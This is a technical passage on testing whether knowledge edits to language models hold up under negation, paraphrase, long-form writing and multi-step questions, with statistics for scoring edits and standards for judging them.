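Their re-editing experiment is more worrying because it shows that an edit that worked once may not work again after a reversal. They edited in the targets, replaced them with false answers, and then restored the original targets. The AlphaEdit model chose the target 79.4% of the time after the first step, but 56.8% after the last. RLEdit fell from 41.9% to 27.8%, and UltraEdit from 37.3% to 34.2%.

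### Negation and true-or-false questions

If a model has learned that the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux is English, it shouldn't complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* with nine locate-then-edit methods, four datasets and two models. They also made the edits in negated form, training the model on "is not English" and testing it with either "is" or "is not". Each run made 2,000 edits in batches of 100.

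These percentages show how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after editing with MEMIT, gave the edit's target word. MQuAKE is a dataset built for multi-step questions, and WikiCounterFact is another set of false facts.

| Edit | Test prompt | CounterFact | ZsRE | MQuAKE | WikiCounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is English" | "is" | 98.2 | 95.5 | 96.7 | 77.5 |
| "is English" | "is not" | 69.4 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 6.2 |
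| "is not English" | "is not" | 97.8 | 94.8 | 95.6 | 73.7 |
| "is not English" | "is" | 81.5 | 83.5 | 79.0 | 43.6 |

The second and fourth rows should be close to zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that editing methods use shortcuts, as an adversarial attack does when it changes an image classifier's answer by adding a little meaningless noise. Their claim that every method collapses on every dataset is too strong, because on WikiCounterFact no method exceeded 8.2% in Llama-3 when the edit was positive and the test prompt was negated. It is unclear why that dataset differs.

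The results on the other datasets fit the way these methods work. The model processes "is" or "is not" only after the subject's name, so both prompts retrieve the same new value, and the rest of the network has to account for the "not". In the most telling case, the fourth row, the editor received a sentence saying that her language is *not* English, and the edit made the model more likely to say that it is.

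Liu and colleagues also turned each edited fact into a statement and asked the model to reply with one word, "True" or "False". On CounterFact, the results were as follows, as percentages:

| Model and method | Writes the target | Calls the new fact true |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT | 98.2 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit | 86.0 | 31.2 |
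| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT | 93.4 | 37.3 |

The scoring lowers the values in the second column somewhat, because Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model labeled true both before and after the edit but apparently kept those whose label changed from true to false.

The test also lacks false statements, so a model that answers "True" to everything would get full marks. This may explain why the Qwen model edited with EMMET, another method, wrote the target for only 38.2% of the facts in MQuAKE but called 74.1% of the new facts true. A tester should ask about at least three statements for each edit, one with the target, one with the old answer and one with an unrelated wrong answer. The model should call only the first one true.

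### What an unedited control would show

A model can fail these tests for reasons unrelated to the edit. An unedited model might complete "The capital of France is not" with "Paris" because "Paris" is so strongly associated with the rest of the sentence. Liu and colleagues don't report how often this happens. If the unedited Llama-3 makes this mistake on 60% of the facts it knows, MEMIT's 69.4% failure rate on CounterFact would be only slightly worse than the unedited model's. If the unedited model makes it on only 5%, nearly all of the 69.4% would be due to the edit.

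The true-or-false results also suggest that the base model matters. After editing with AlphaEdit, Qwen produced the target answer somewhat less often than Llama, but it labeled less than half the share of new facts as true that Llama did. Qwen may be less likely to answer "True" to any statement. The test also adds a chat format and a strict instruction that were absent during editing, and a change of format alone can undo an edit. To check whether the format is the cause, the tester can ask the plain question in the same chat format.

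The unedited model provides a partial control for multiple choice. Without a passage, it chose the target in 33.7% of cases, so it chose its own earlier answer in at most 66.3%. The model after AlphaEdit was more consistent about its new facts (79.4%) than the unedited model was about its own answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the ZsRE targets were mostly true and the unedited model may have recognised some of them. The baseline also depends on the format. In a separate check of prompt wordings, the unedited model chose the target about 40% of the time with two options and 50% with three. Still, AlphaEdit and RLEdit scored very differently on the same base model, so multiple choice measures something about the edit.

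A proper control, like the baseline for paraphrases, runs the same tests on facts that the unedited model already knows, with a false answer of the same kind as the competing option. Only the extra failures among edited facts are evidence against the edit. The negation results are currently the weakest evidence about editing, because no one has subtracted this baseline. The exception is the test with negated edits, since a general weakness with "not" wouldn't explain why the model starts to give "English" as Darrieux's language.

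### Longer text

An edited model can give a short answer that fits the edit, then contradict it a sentence later. Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, looked for such contradictions in models that are now several generations old. In each test, they asked the model for two separate articles, one about the edited subject and one about something closely related. If the edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the second article was about the Champ de Mars, the park in Paris where the tower stands.

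Some results were incoherent. One edited model wrote that Nintendo created the iPod and, in the next sentence, that Apple did. Another described the writer Paul Guimard as a cousin of Benoîte Groult in one article and as her husband in the other. After an edit to Guimard's birthplace, a model invented a different Paul Guimard, a Russian cosplayer born in the 1980s.

These examples come from the lowest-rated outputs, so they show what can go wrong and not how often. A classifier trained on ratings by GPT-4 and by people scored a larger sample from 1 to 7. The averages for Llama-2-7b-chat were:

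| What the classifier rated | No edit | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject's article reflects the edit | 2.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| The subject's article keeps other facts right | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| The subject's article doesn't contradict itself | 6.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| The two articles agree | 6.6 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

The edits mainly damaged other facts about the subject, and contradictions within an article were less of a problem. Some of those other facts should change, though, since an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should also move it to Italy. The ratings are also rough, because agreement among the human raters was poor.

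Short test scores barely predicted these results. Their correlations with the ratings for other facts and for self-contradiction were all between −0.08 and 0.05, so it is worth reading some longer output whatever the short scores are. For the Stern edit, the tester can ask for a paragraph about Stern and, in a new conversation, one about Coppola. The second may leave out the marriage or name another wife, because a model stores the two directions of a fact separately. The unedited model should write both paragraphs too, since it also makes mistakes.

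### Reasoning with the new fact in conversation

There is good evidence that editing is less shallow than it looks from the results so far. Ye and colleagues asked edited chat models multi-step questions in their normal chat format, with no special instructions. After the Spike Hughes edit, they asked which famous food is associated with the city he comes from. A model that uses the new fact should answer cheesesteaks, a Philadelphia speciality.

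A second model gave each answer from 0 to 5 points for its use of the new fact, with 0 for an answer based on the old one. These are the averages, rescaled to 100:

| Model | No edit | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

Human raters scored 100 of the answers and mostly agreed with the judge (correlation 0.88). Most answers got either full marks or zero. With ROME in Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7% got full marks and 24.2% got zero, so an average of 66 doesn't mean the typical answer was two-thirds right.

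Earlier researchers had found that edited models were bad at questions that combine an edited fact with another fact. Ye and colleagues attribute this largely to the tests, which typically gave the model an unfinished sentence and checked whether the final answer was the most likely continuation. This left no room to work through the steps. A chat model can first write that Hughes comes from Philadelphia and then write what Philadelphia is known for. The edit has to supply only the first step, because the model already has the information for the second. After ROME edits, 81.3% of Qwen3.5-9B's correct answers went through the steps in this order.

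Ye and colleagues argue that stronger models reason better with edited facts. Their results trend that way, but they cover only four models, and the smallest, with half a billion parameters, still scored nearly 50. A model that size reasons weakly, so something other than reasoning ability must be contributing to its score.

One possible explanation is the subject shortcut. If the edit makes "Philadelphia" likely whenever Hughes comes up, that supplies the answer to the first step of a multi-step question. A badly targeted edit can therefore still produce good multi-step answers, as MEMIT's edits to Qwen3.5-9B did.

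The sample answers show that an edit can change other things the model says about a subject, even when its reasoning is sound. One edit changed the original language of *Mariana Pineda*, a Spanish play, to Tamil. When asked where that language is official, the model correctly listed places where Tamil is official, but it also called the play a Tamil epic poem.

This is still the most realistic test in this section for an edit that people will use in a chat assistant. It should go with a question about another relation, to check whether the model also uses the new fact where it doesn't apply. Ye and colleagues tested only single edits, so their results don't show whether the reasoning still works after many edits.

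### Training on documents instead

Another way to put a fact into a model is synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on many documents written as if the fact were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with stating the fact in the prompt, using 24 false facts and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each fact, another model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and similar texts, which they mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

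The researchers tested the edits with more than paraphrases. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, a task that depends on the fact without mentioning it. They also asked for a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, where hotter ovens would wear out sooner. To test how robust the edit was, they told the model that its training had included something false, or had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.

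AlphaEdit did badly throughout and often installed one aspect of a fact without the rest. Models that had the fact in their prompt used it in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged. The document-trained models used the fact and mostly defended it, except when it contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied the law in physics problems, but it could still identify the claim as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

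The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which replaces one object with another. Slocum and colleagues wanted to install detailed stories with causes and consequences, so they had to break each story into single-sentence edits. The documents also gave the other method far more information about what follows from the fact. The results are strong evidence that AlphaEdit is the wrong tool for a story like the one about cakes, but weaker evidence about an edit as simple as the name of Stern's husband.

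Sutradhar and Roger (2026) point out in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that training on documents requires another run for each new set of facts. They also found side effects when they trained 25 versions of Qwen3-8B on one false fact each, with 10,000 documents per fact. The models became worse at telling real things from fictional ones when asked about places such as Hogwarts or an invented river, although their scores on three tests of general ability, including MMLU, hardly changed.

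To avoid a separate training run for each fact, they trained a single model on documents about thousands of facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt. On simple questions about facts outside its training, the share of answers that used the prompted fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. This model kept more of its ability to tell what is real, but when challenged it abandoned its facts more easily than the models trained on one fact each.

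Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt as its source. Its scores improved on several tests, but they warn that those scores are harder to trust because the training targeted the behaviour that the tests measure. For the same reason, an edit tuned using any check in this section needs to be judged with a different check.

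## Adding up the failures and judging the edit

Once every answer has a label, the tester has to turn the labels into a few figures and decide whether the edits are good enough. In the constructed example used here, a tester makes 200 edits, each in a fresh copy of the model, and asks about each fact twice. Rows group the edits by the answer to the original wording, and columns by the answer to a paraphrase:

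| Original wording | Paraphrase: right | Paraphrase: partial | Paraphrase: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 105 | 15 | 30 | 150 |
| Partial | 6 | 14 | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong | 2 | 3 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 113 | 32 | 55 | 200 |

"Partial" stands for a partial-token error and "wrong" for a full factual failure. There are no contradicted answers, to keep the table small.

### Six figures from one table

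A report could quote any of these figures as the success rate:

| Figure | Calculation | Result | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the original wording | 150/200 | 75% | The 45 edits that worked and then failed on the paraphrase |
| Right on the paraphrase | 113/200 | 56.5% | That 45 of the 87 failures are paraphrase losses and 42 are edits that had already failed |
| Right on both | 105/200 | 52.5% | Whether the other 95 edits failed once or twice |
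| Retention | 105/150 | 70% | The 50 edits that failed in the original wording |
| Half credit, original wording | (150 + 15)/200 | 0.825 | How many answers were fully right |
| Half credit, paraphrase | (113 + 16)/200 | 0.645 | The same |

Subtracting one total from another is also misleading. 45 edits were lost under paraphrase, but the number of right answers falls by only 37 because eight other edits failed in the original wording and came out right on the paraphrase. The partial totals are nearly equal (30 and then 32), but only 14 edits are in both, so the totals don't represent a stable group of half-working edits.

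Retention is the best single measure of paraphrase loss because it leaves out edits that never worked, but this also makes it easy to misuse. A method that worked on only ten of the 200 facts and kept seven of them under paraphrase would also score 70%, and those ten were probably the easy ones. Two methods' retention rates are comparable only on facts where both worked. Interpreting retention also requires the unedited model's rate under paraphrase, on facts it already knew, as a baseline.

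If partly right answers get half credit, a score of s means that the share of fully right answers is between 2s − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and s. For example, a score of 0.645 could mean that 64.5% of answers were fully right and the rest wrong, or that 29% were fully right and the rest partly right.

### How precise the figures are

The retention rate comes from 150 edits, so chance could have moved it by several points. For a success rate p̂ from n independent edits, the Wilson interval is

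$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.70 and n = 150, it runs from about 62% to 77%.

The more familiar interval, p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 63% to 77% here, so the choice of interval hardly matters at this sample size. It does matter for small groups, because the familiar interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which needs a large sample. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that the familiar 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

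In the example, two of the 20 edits that were wrong in the original wording came out right on the paraphrase. The usual normal-approximation interval for that 10% rate runs from −3% to 23%, which includes impossible negative rates. The Wilson interval runs from 3% to 30%. Of the 30 edits that were partly right in the original wording, six came out right on the paraphrase, a rate of 20% with a Wilson interval from 9% to 37%. These counts are much too small to show that partly right edits do better under rewording than wrong ones.

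*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The tester needs an interval to estimate how the method will do on the next 200 facts. If only these 200 facts and these exact prompts matter, a count is enough, apart from any randomness in the model's output. The paraphrases are always a sample, because users will word their questions in ways the tester didn't think of.

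The interval also doesn't account for the tester's choices. Messing (2026) argues in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that a different prompt wording, temperature or judge can shift results enough to reverse a ranking, and that ordinary intervals ignore this. More data doesn't help, because it narrows the interval around a figure that these choices may have skewed. If the 15 answers that went from right to partial were all surnames, such as "Coppola", and a second grader marked surnames as right, retention would rise from 70% to 80%, which is outside the interval. The rule about surnames can therefore matter more than the chance selection of facts for the test, so the tester should calculate the figures under both rules.

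### Several paraphrases of one edit

Suppose the tester writes five paraphrases for each of the 150 edits that worked, and collects 750 answers. These don't count as 750 independent results, because five answers about Stern's husband tend to be right or wrong together. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the usual correction from survey research, the design effect:

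$$D = 1 + \rho\,(m-1)$$

Here m is the number of paraphrases per edit, and ρ is the correlation between two answers about the same edit. If ρ is 0.5, then D is 3, and the 750 answers carry as much information as 250 independent ones. At 70% retention, the margin of error is then 5.7 points. Treating all 750 answers as independent would give 3.3 points, which is too small. One paraphrase per edit would give 7.3 points, so the extra paraphrases do reduce the margin, but by less than the same number of independent answers would.

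The correction can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured it on a set of maths problems that each appear in several languages, much as one edit is tested with several paraphrases, though the parallel is only fairly close. Allowing for the groups raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.28 with ten versions of each problem. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

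The simplest safe method is to score each edit by the share of its paraphrases that came out right, then calculate the average and its standard error from those 150 scores. An edit that survives four out of five paraphrases scores 0.8. If the tester samples several answers to each paraphrase, they average those answers first. With fewer than about 50 edits, the usual corrections for grouping tend to give intervals that are too narrow. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the groups was accurate at every sample size.

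Sometimes the group is bigger than one edit. Park and Jo wrote one paraphrase per relation for their KAMEL tests, so all the facts about, say, birthplaces share a template. One awkward template can lower the score of every fact that uses it. In that case the tester should treat the relation as the group.

### When half credit is reasonable

Half credit is useful while someone is developing or comparing methods. If a change to an editor turns 40 wrong answers into partly right ones, something has improved, but a count of right answers wouldn't show it. Half credit can also help find the cause of a failure. The 45 paraphrase losses in the example lower a count of right answers by 45 points but a half-credit score by only 37.5, because 15 of those answers kept part of the target. That is a reason to look at individual tokens before concluding that the edit had no effect on the new wording.

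The weight of one half is arbitrary, though, and it can determine which method ranks higher. Suppose a second method gets 156 answers right and 10 partly right in the original wording, against 150 and 30 for the first. With half credit, the first method leads by 165 to 161. With no credit for partly right answers, the second leads by 156 to 150. The order flips at a weight of 0.3, and nobody has a good argument for preferring 0.5 to 0.2. When the ranking depends on the weight, the fair conclusion is that the two methods fail in different ways.

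The usual formula for the standard error of a success rate assumes that every score is 0 or 1, and Miller points out that it gives intervals that are too wide for fractional scores. For the 0.825 in the example, the formula gives a standard error of 0.027, while the actual spread of the scores gives 0.023.

Half credit is still unsuitable for deciding whether users will get a true answer, because "Horacio Quiroga" is as false as "Diego Rivera". In the example, users get the truth three times in four, but the score of 0.825 suggests about five times in six. Half credit can even rank answers in the wrong order for users, since "Horacio Quiroga" gets half a point and "I don't know" gets none, although the refusal misleads nobody.

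### Repairing both failures at once

If partial-token errors and paraphrase losses have separate causes, fixing one should leave the other in place, and fixing both should help more than fixing either alone. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* comes closest to testing this directly, in an experiment on the diffusion model LLaDA. The experiment started with an editor that already had a repair for paraphrase loss, which fits the edit to statements with part of the relation hidden. It then added Park and Jo's repair for partial errors, which also fits the edit to half-finished answers.

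Both versions faced the same 2,272 QAEdit questions, all of which the unedited model had got completely wrong. The model wrote its answers freely, and each answer scored 1, 0.5 or 0. The first three columns of figures are percentages:

| Wording | Repairs | Right | Partial | Wrong | Half-credit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Paraphrase loss only | 17.6 | 14.9 | 67.5 | 0.25 |
| Original | Both | 35.0 | 16.1 | 48.9 | 0.43 |
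| Paraphrase | Paraphrase loss only | 12.6 | 12.9 | 74.5 | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase | Both | 26.7 | 17.0 | 56.3 | 0.35 |

Fully right answers roughly doubled for both wordings, far more than sampling error could produce with this many questions. The researchers call the two failures "orthogonal", with one concerning how the model fills in its answer and the other how the question reaches the edit.

One pattern in the figures supports them. If an edit must both produce the whole answer and survive the rewording to succeed on a paraphrase, and the added repair helps only with producing the whole answer, then the repair should multiply the original-wording and paraphrase scores by about the same factor. It multiplied them by 2.0 and 2.1. The paraphrase score was 72% of the original-wording score before the repair was added and 76% after.

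But the share of partial answers rose, slightly in the original wording and by four points on the paraphrases. It should have fallen if the new repair had simply completed half-right names. Instead, the share of wrong answers fell by about 18 points in each wording. Perhaps many partial answers became right while wrong ones became partial and replaced them, but only a table that follows each answer from one editor to the other could show that. Either way, a repair designed for partial errors helped many answers that had earned no credit.

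The researchers tested an editor with neither repair (14.9% right in the original wording), one with only the paraphrase repair and one with both, but not one with only the partial-error repair. If the two repairs work independently, the untested editor should get about 30% to 32% right. If it got 35%, the paraphrase repair would add nothing to the partial-error repair. The combined editor also fitted each edit to more versions of the statement than before, so part of its gain may come from the number of versions rather than their content.

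A breakdown by answer length should help here, since an answer can be half-finished only when the target has several tokens. But the published breakdown seems to compare the combined editor's scores on paraphrases with the earlier editor's scores on the original wording. The combined editor's figures are labeled as original-wording scores, but their average, weighted by the number of questions of each length, is 26.8%. That is close to its paraphrase score of 26.7%, not its original-wording score of 35.0%. The earlier editor's figures do match its original-wording score. The paper concludes that the combined repair removes most of the difficulty with long answers, which may be right, but this comparison can't establish it.

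Park and Jo's own results fill part of the gap, because they used the partial-error repair without the other one. These are success rates on KAMEL before and after the repair. The last column divides the paraphrase score by the original score:

| Model | Tokens in target | Original wording | Paraphrase | Paraphrase as share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 2 | 0.60 → 0.87 | 0.36 → 0.52 | 60% → 60% |
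| LLaDA | 3 | 0.33 → 0.76 | 0.20 → 0.36 | 61% → 47% |
| LLaDA | 4 | 0.27 → 0.73 | 0.14 → 0.36 | 52% → 49% |
| Dream | 2 | 0.88 → 0.99 | 0.39 → 0.80 | 44% → 81% |
| Dream | 3 | 0.47 → 0.90 | 0.17 → 0.68 | 36% → 76% |
| Dream | 4 | 0.34 → 0.80 | 0.20 → 0.60 | 59% → 75% |

In LLaDA the two failures look separate. The repair made far more edits work, but the share of working edits that carried over to a paraphrase stayed the same or dropped. In Dream the same repair also removed much of the paraphrase loss. With two-token targets there was little left to fix in the original wording, yet the paraphrase score doubled. Fitting an edit under more varied conditions may make it more robust in general, at least in some models. The last column only approximates retention, since some paraphrase successes may come from edits that failed in the original wording, but that is unlikely to explain a rise from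 44% to 81%.

There is good reason to count the two failures separately and to test for each. The evidence that they have independent causes is decent for LLaDA and poor for Dream, and it doesn't cover left-to-right models. Even with the combined editor, the models gave completely wrong answers to about half of the original questions and more than half of the paraphrases. The researchers don't consider results at this level good enough for deployment.

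### From pattern to verdict

For a single edit, the pair of labels usually narrows down the cause and suggests what to do next. The tester should check the last two rows of the table first.

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Next test | Possible repair | Verdict for now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on both | The edit took hold, or the target now appears whenever the subject does | Other questions about the subject | None needed if these pass | Accept provisionally |
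| Right, then the old answer on the paraphrase | The edit barely acts on the new wording, or the old answer starts further ahead there | Change the wording one step at a time | Fit the edit to varied wordings | Works only for some wordings |
| Right, then partial on the paraphrase | The edit acts more weakly, and a later token loses | Probabilities at the first wrong token | Varied wordings, or a stronger edit | Paraphrase loss, with some effect left |
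| The same partial answer on both | A competing token wins, or a diffusion model loses the edit partway through | Supply the correct first token | Strengthen the failing token, or fit half-finished answers | The edit did something but failed |
| The old answer on both | The edit is too weak, or the method didn't recognise the question | Target's probability before and after | A stronger edit or another method | No visible effect |
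| A new wrong answer on both | The target never took hold, or later changes displaced it | Repeat the edit in a fresh copy | Change the order of edits, or the method | Failed, and possibly harmful |
| Wrong, then right on the paraphrase | The model may have known the answer in that wording | Ask the unedited model the paraphrase | Depends on the result | No credit to the edit yet |
| Right, then a contradiction | The edit didn't cover what follows the target | The same format with known facts | Include the end of the answer in the edit | Not a success |
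| Target given to other questions about the subject | The edit attached the target to the name alone | Free answers about other relations | A gentler edit | Reject, even if all paraphrases pass |
| Many unrelated answers wrong | General damage | A general test such as MMLU | Return to an undamaged copy | Reject the whole model |

In the 200-edit example, 105 edits belong in the first row and 45 in the next two. The 14 edits that were partial both times need checking before they go in the fourth row, because an edited model can answer "Horacio Quiroga" the first time and "Francis Coppola" the second.

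For the last two rows, counting right and wrong answers may miss early damage. Liu and colleagues, in their work on locality, compare the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token u after an unrelated question q:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_u P_{\text{before}}(u \mid q)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{before}}(u \mid q)}{P_{\text{after}}(u \mid q)}$$

The measure is zero if the edit changed nothing, and it can rise well before the model's top answer changes. It needs no reference answer, so it doesn't matter whether the model knew the fact. Researchers have used it as a baseline for their own measures of the same kind, which tracked the strength of an editor's safeguards much more closely than the usual locality scores did. It has no natural pass mark, so it is better for choosing between two edits than for approving one.

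### Standards for different uses

Whether the 200 results are acceptable depends on what the edited model is used for. Requirements for AI systems vary widely with the application, as NIST (2026) notes in introducing a testing framework called TEVV-Athlon.

**A research comparison** has no pass mark. If every other method gets 40% of paraphrases right, 56.5% is a good result. The aim is to find out whether the difference between methods is real, and the best way is to test them on the same facts and compare the results fact by fact. Suppose a second method is right on both wordings for 121 of the 200 facts, against 105 for the first. If the results are treated as two separate samples, the eight-point difference has a margin of error of 9.7 points, so it could be chance. But if a fact-by-fact comparison shows that 30 facts worked only with the second method and 14 only with the first, the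 margin drops to 6.4 points and the second method is ahead. Miller calls this gain in precision free because it takes no extra data. Researchers should still publish the full three-by-three table and repeat the comparison with another judge and another prompt format.

**A correction in a deployed system** has to pass by itself, because users ask about particular facts and don't care about the average. It should be tested in the format that users see, and partly right answers don't count. A sensible minimum is a right answer to the original wording and to at least 19 of 20 varied paraphrases, with no new errors about the same subject. The Wilson interval for 19 out of 20 starts at 76%, so this standard suits facts where an occasional mistake does little harm. The tester should also compare the edit with the alternatives. A correction that works nine times in ten may be better than an old answer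 that is always wrong, but putting the fact in the prompt might work better than either.

By that standard, the results in the example don't justify shipping all 200 edits. The tester also can't just keep the 105 that passed, because each passed only one paraphrase. With the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, an edit that survived one paraphrase has an 85% chance of surviving another, so about 16 of the 105 would fail a second one. The tester needs to check these 105 edits on new paraphrases and discard any that fail. The tester then needs to make the remaining edits together in a clean copy of the model and test them all again, because edits that work alone can interfere with each other.

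**A fact where an error does harm**, such as the maximum dose of a drug, calls for a much stricter standard. A partial answer may be the most dangerous kind, because "50 mg" looks as credible as "500 mg". Graders should count a partial answer as a failure and prefer a refusal to either a partial or a wrong answer. The tester needs about 300 independent wordings without a failure to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of wordings fail. Three hundred variations on ten templates amount to far fewer independent wordings. The test also has to use the deployed system's sampling settings, and the tester has to repeat it after every further edit or round of training.

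Few edits will pass a test like this, and one that does could still fail on an untested question. For such facts, the system should look up the answer in a maintained source each time, and a person should check it when the stakes justify it. An edit can still be a useful backup because it makes the model less likely to contradict the source.
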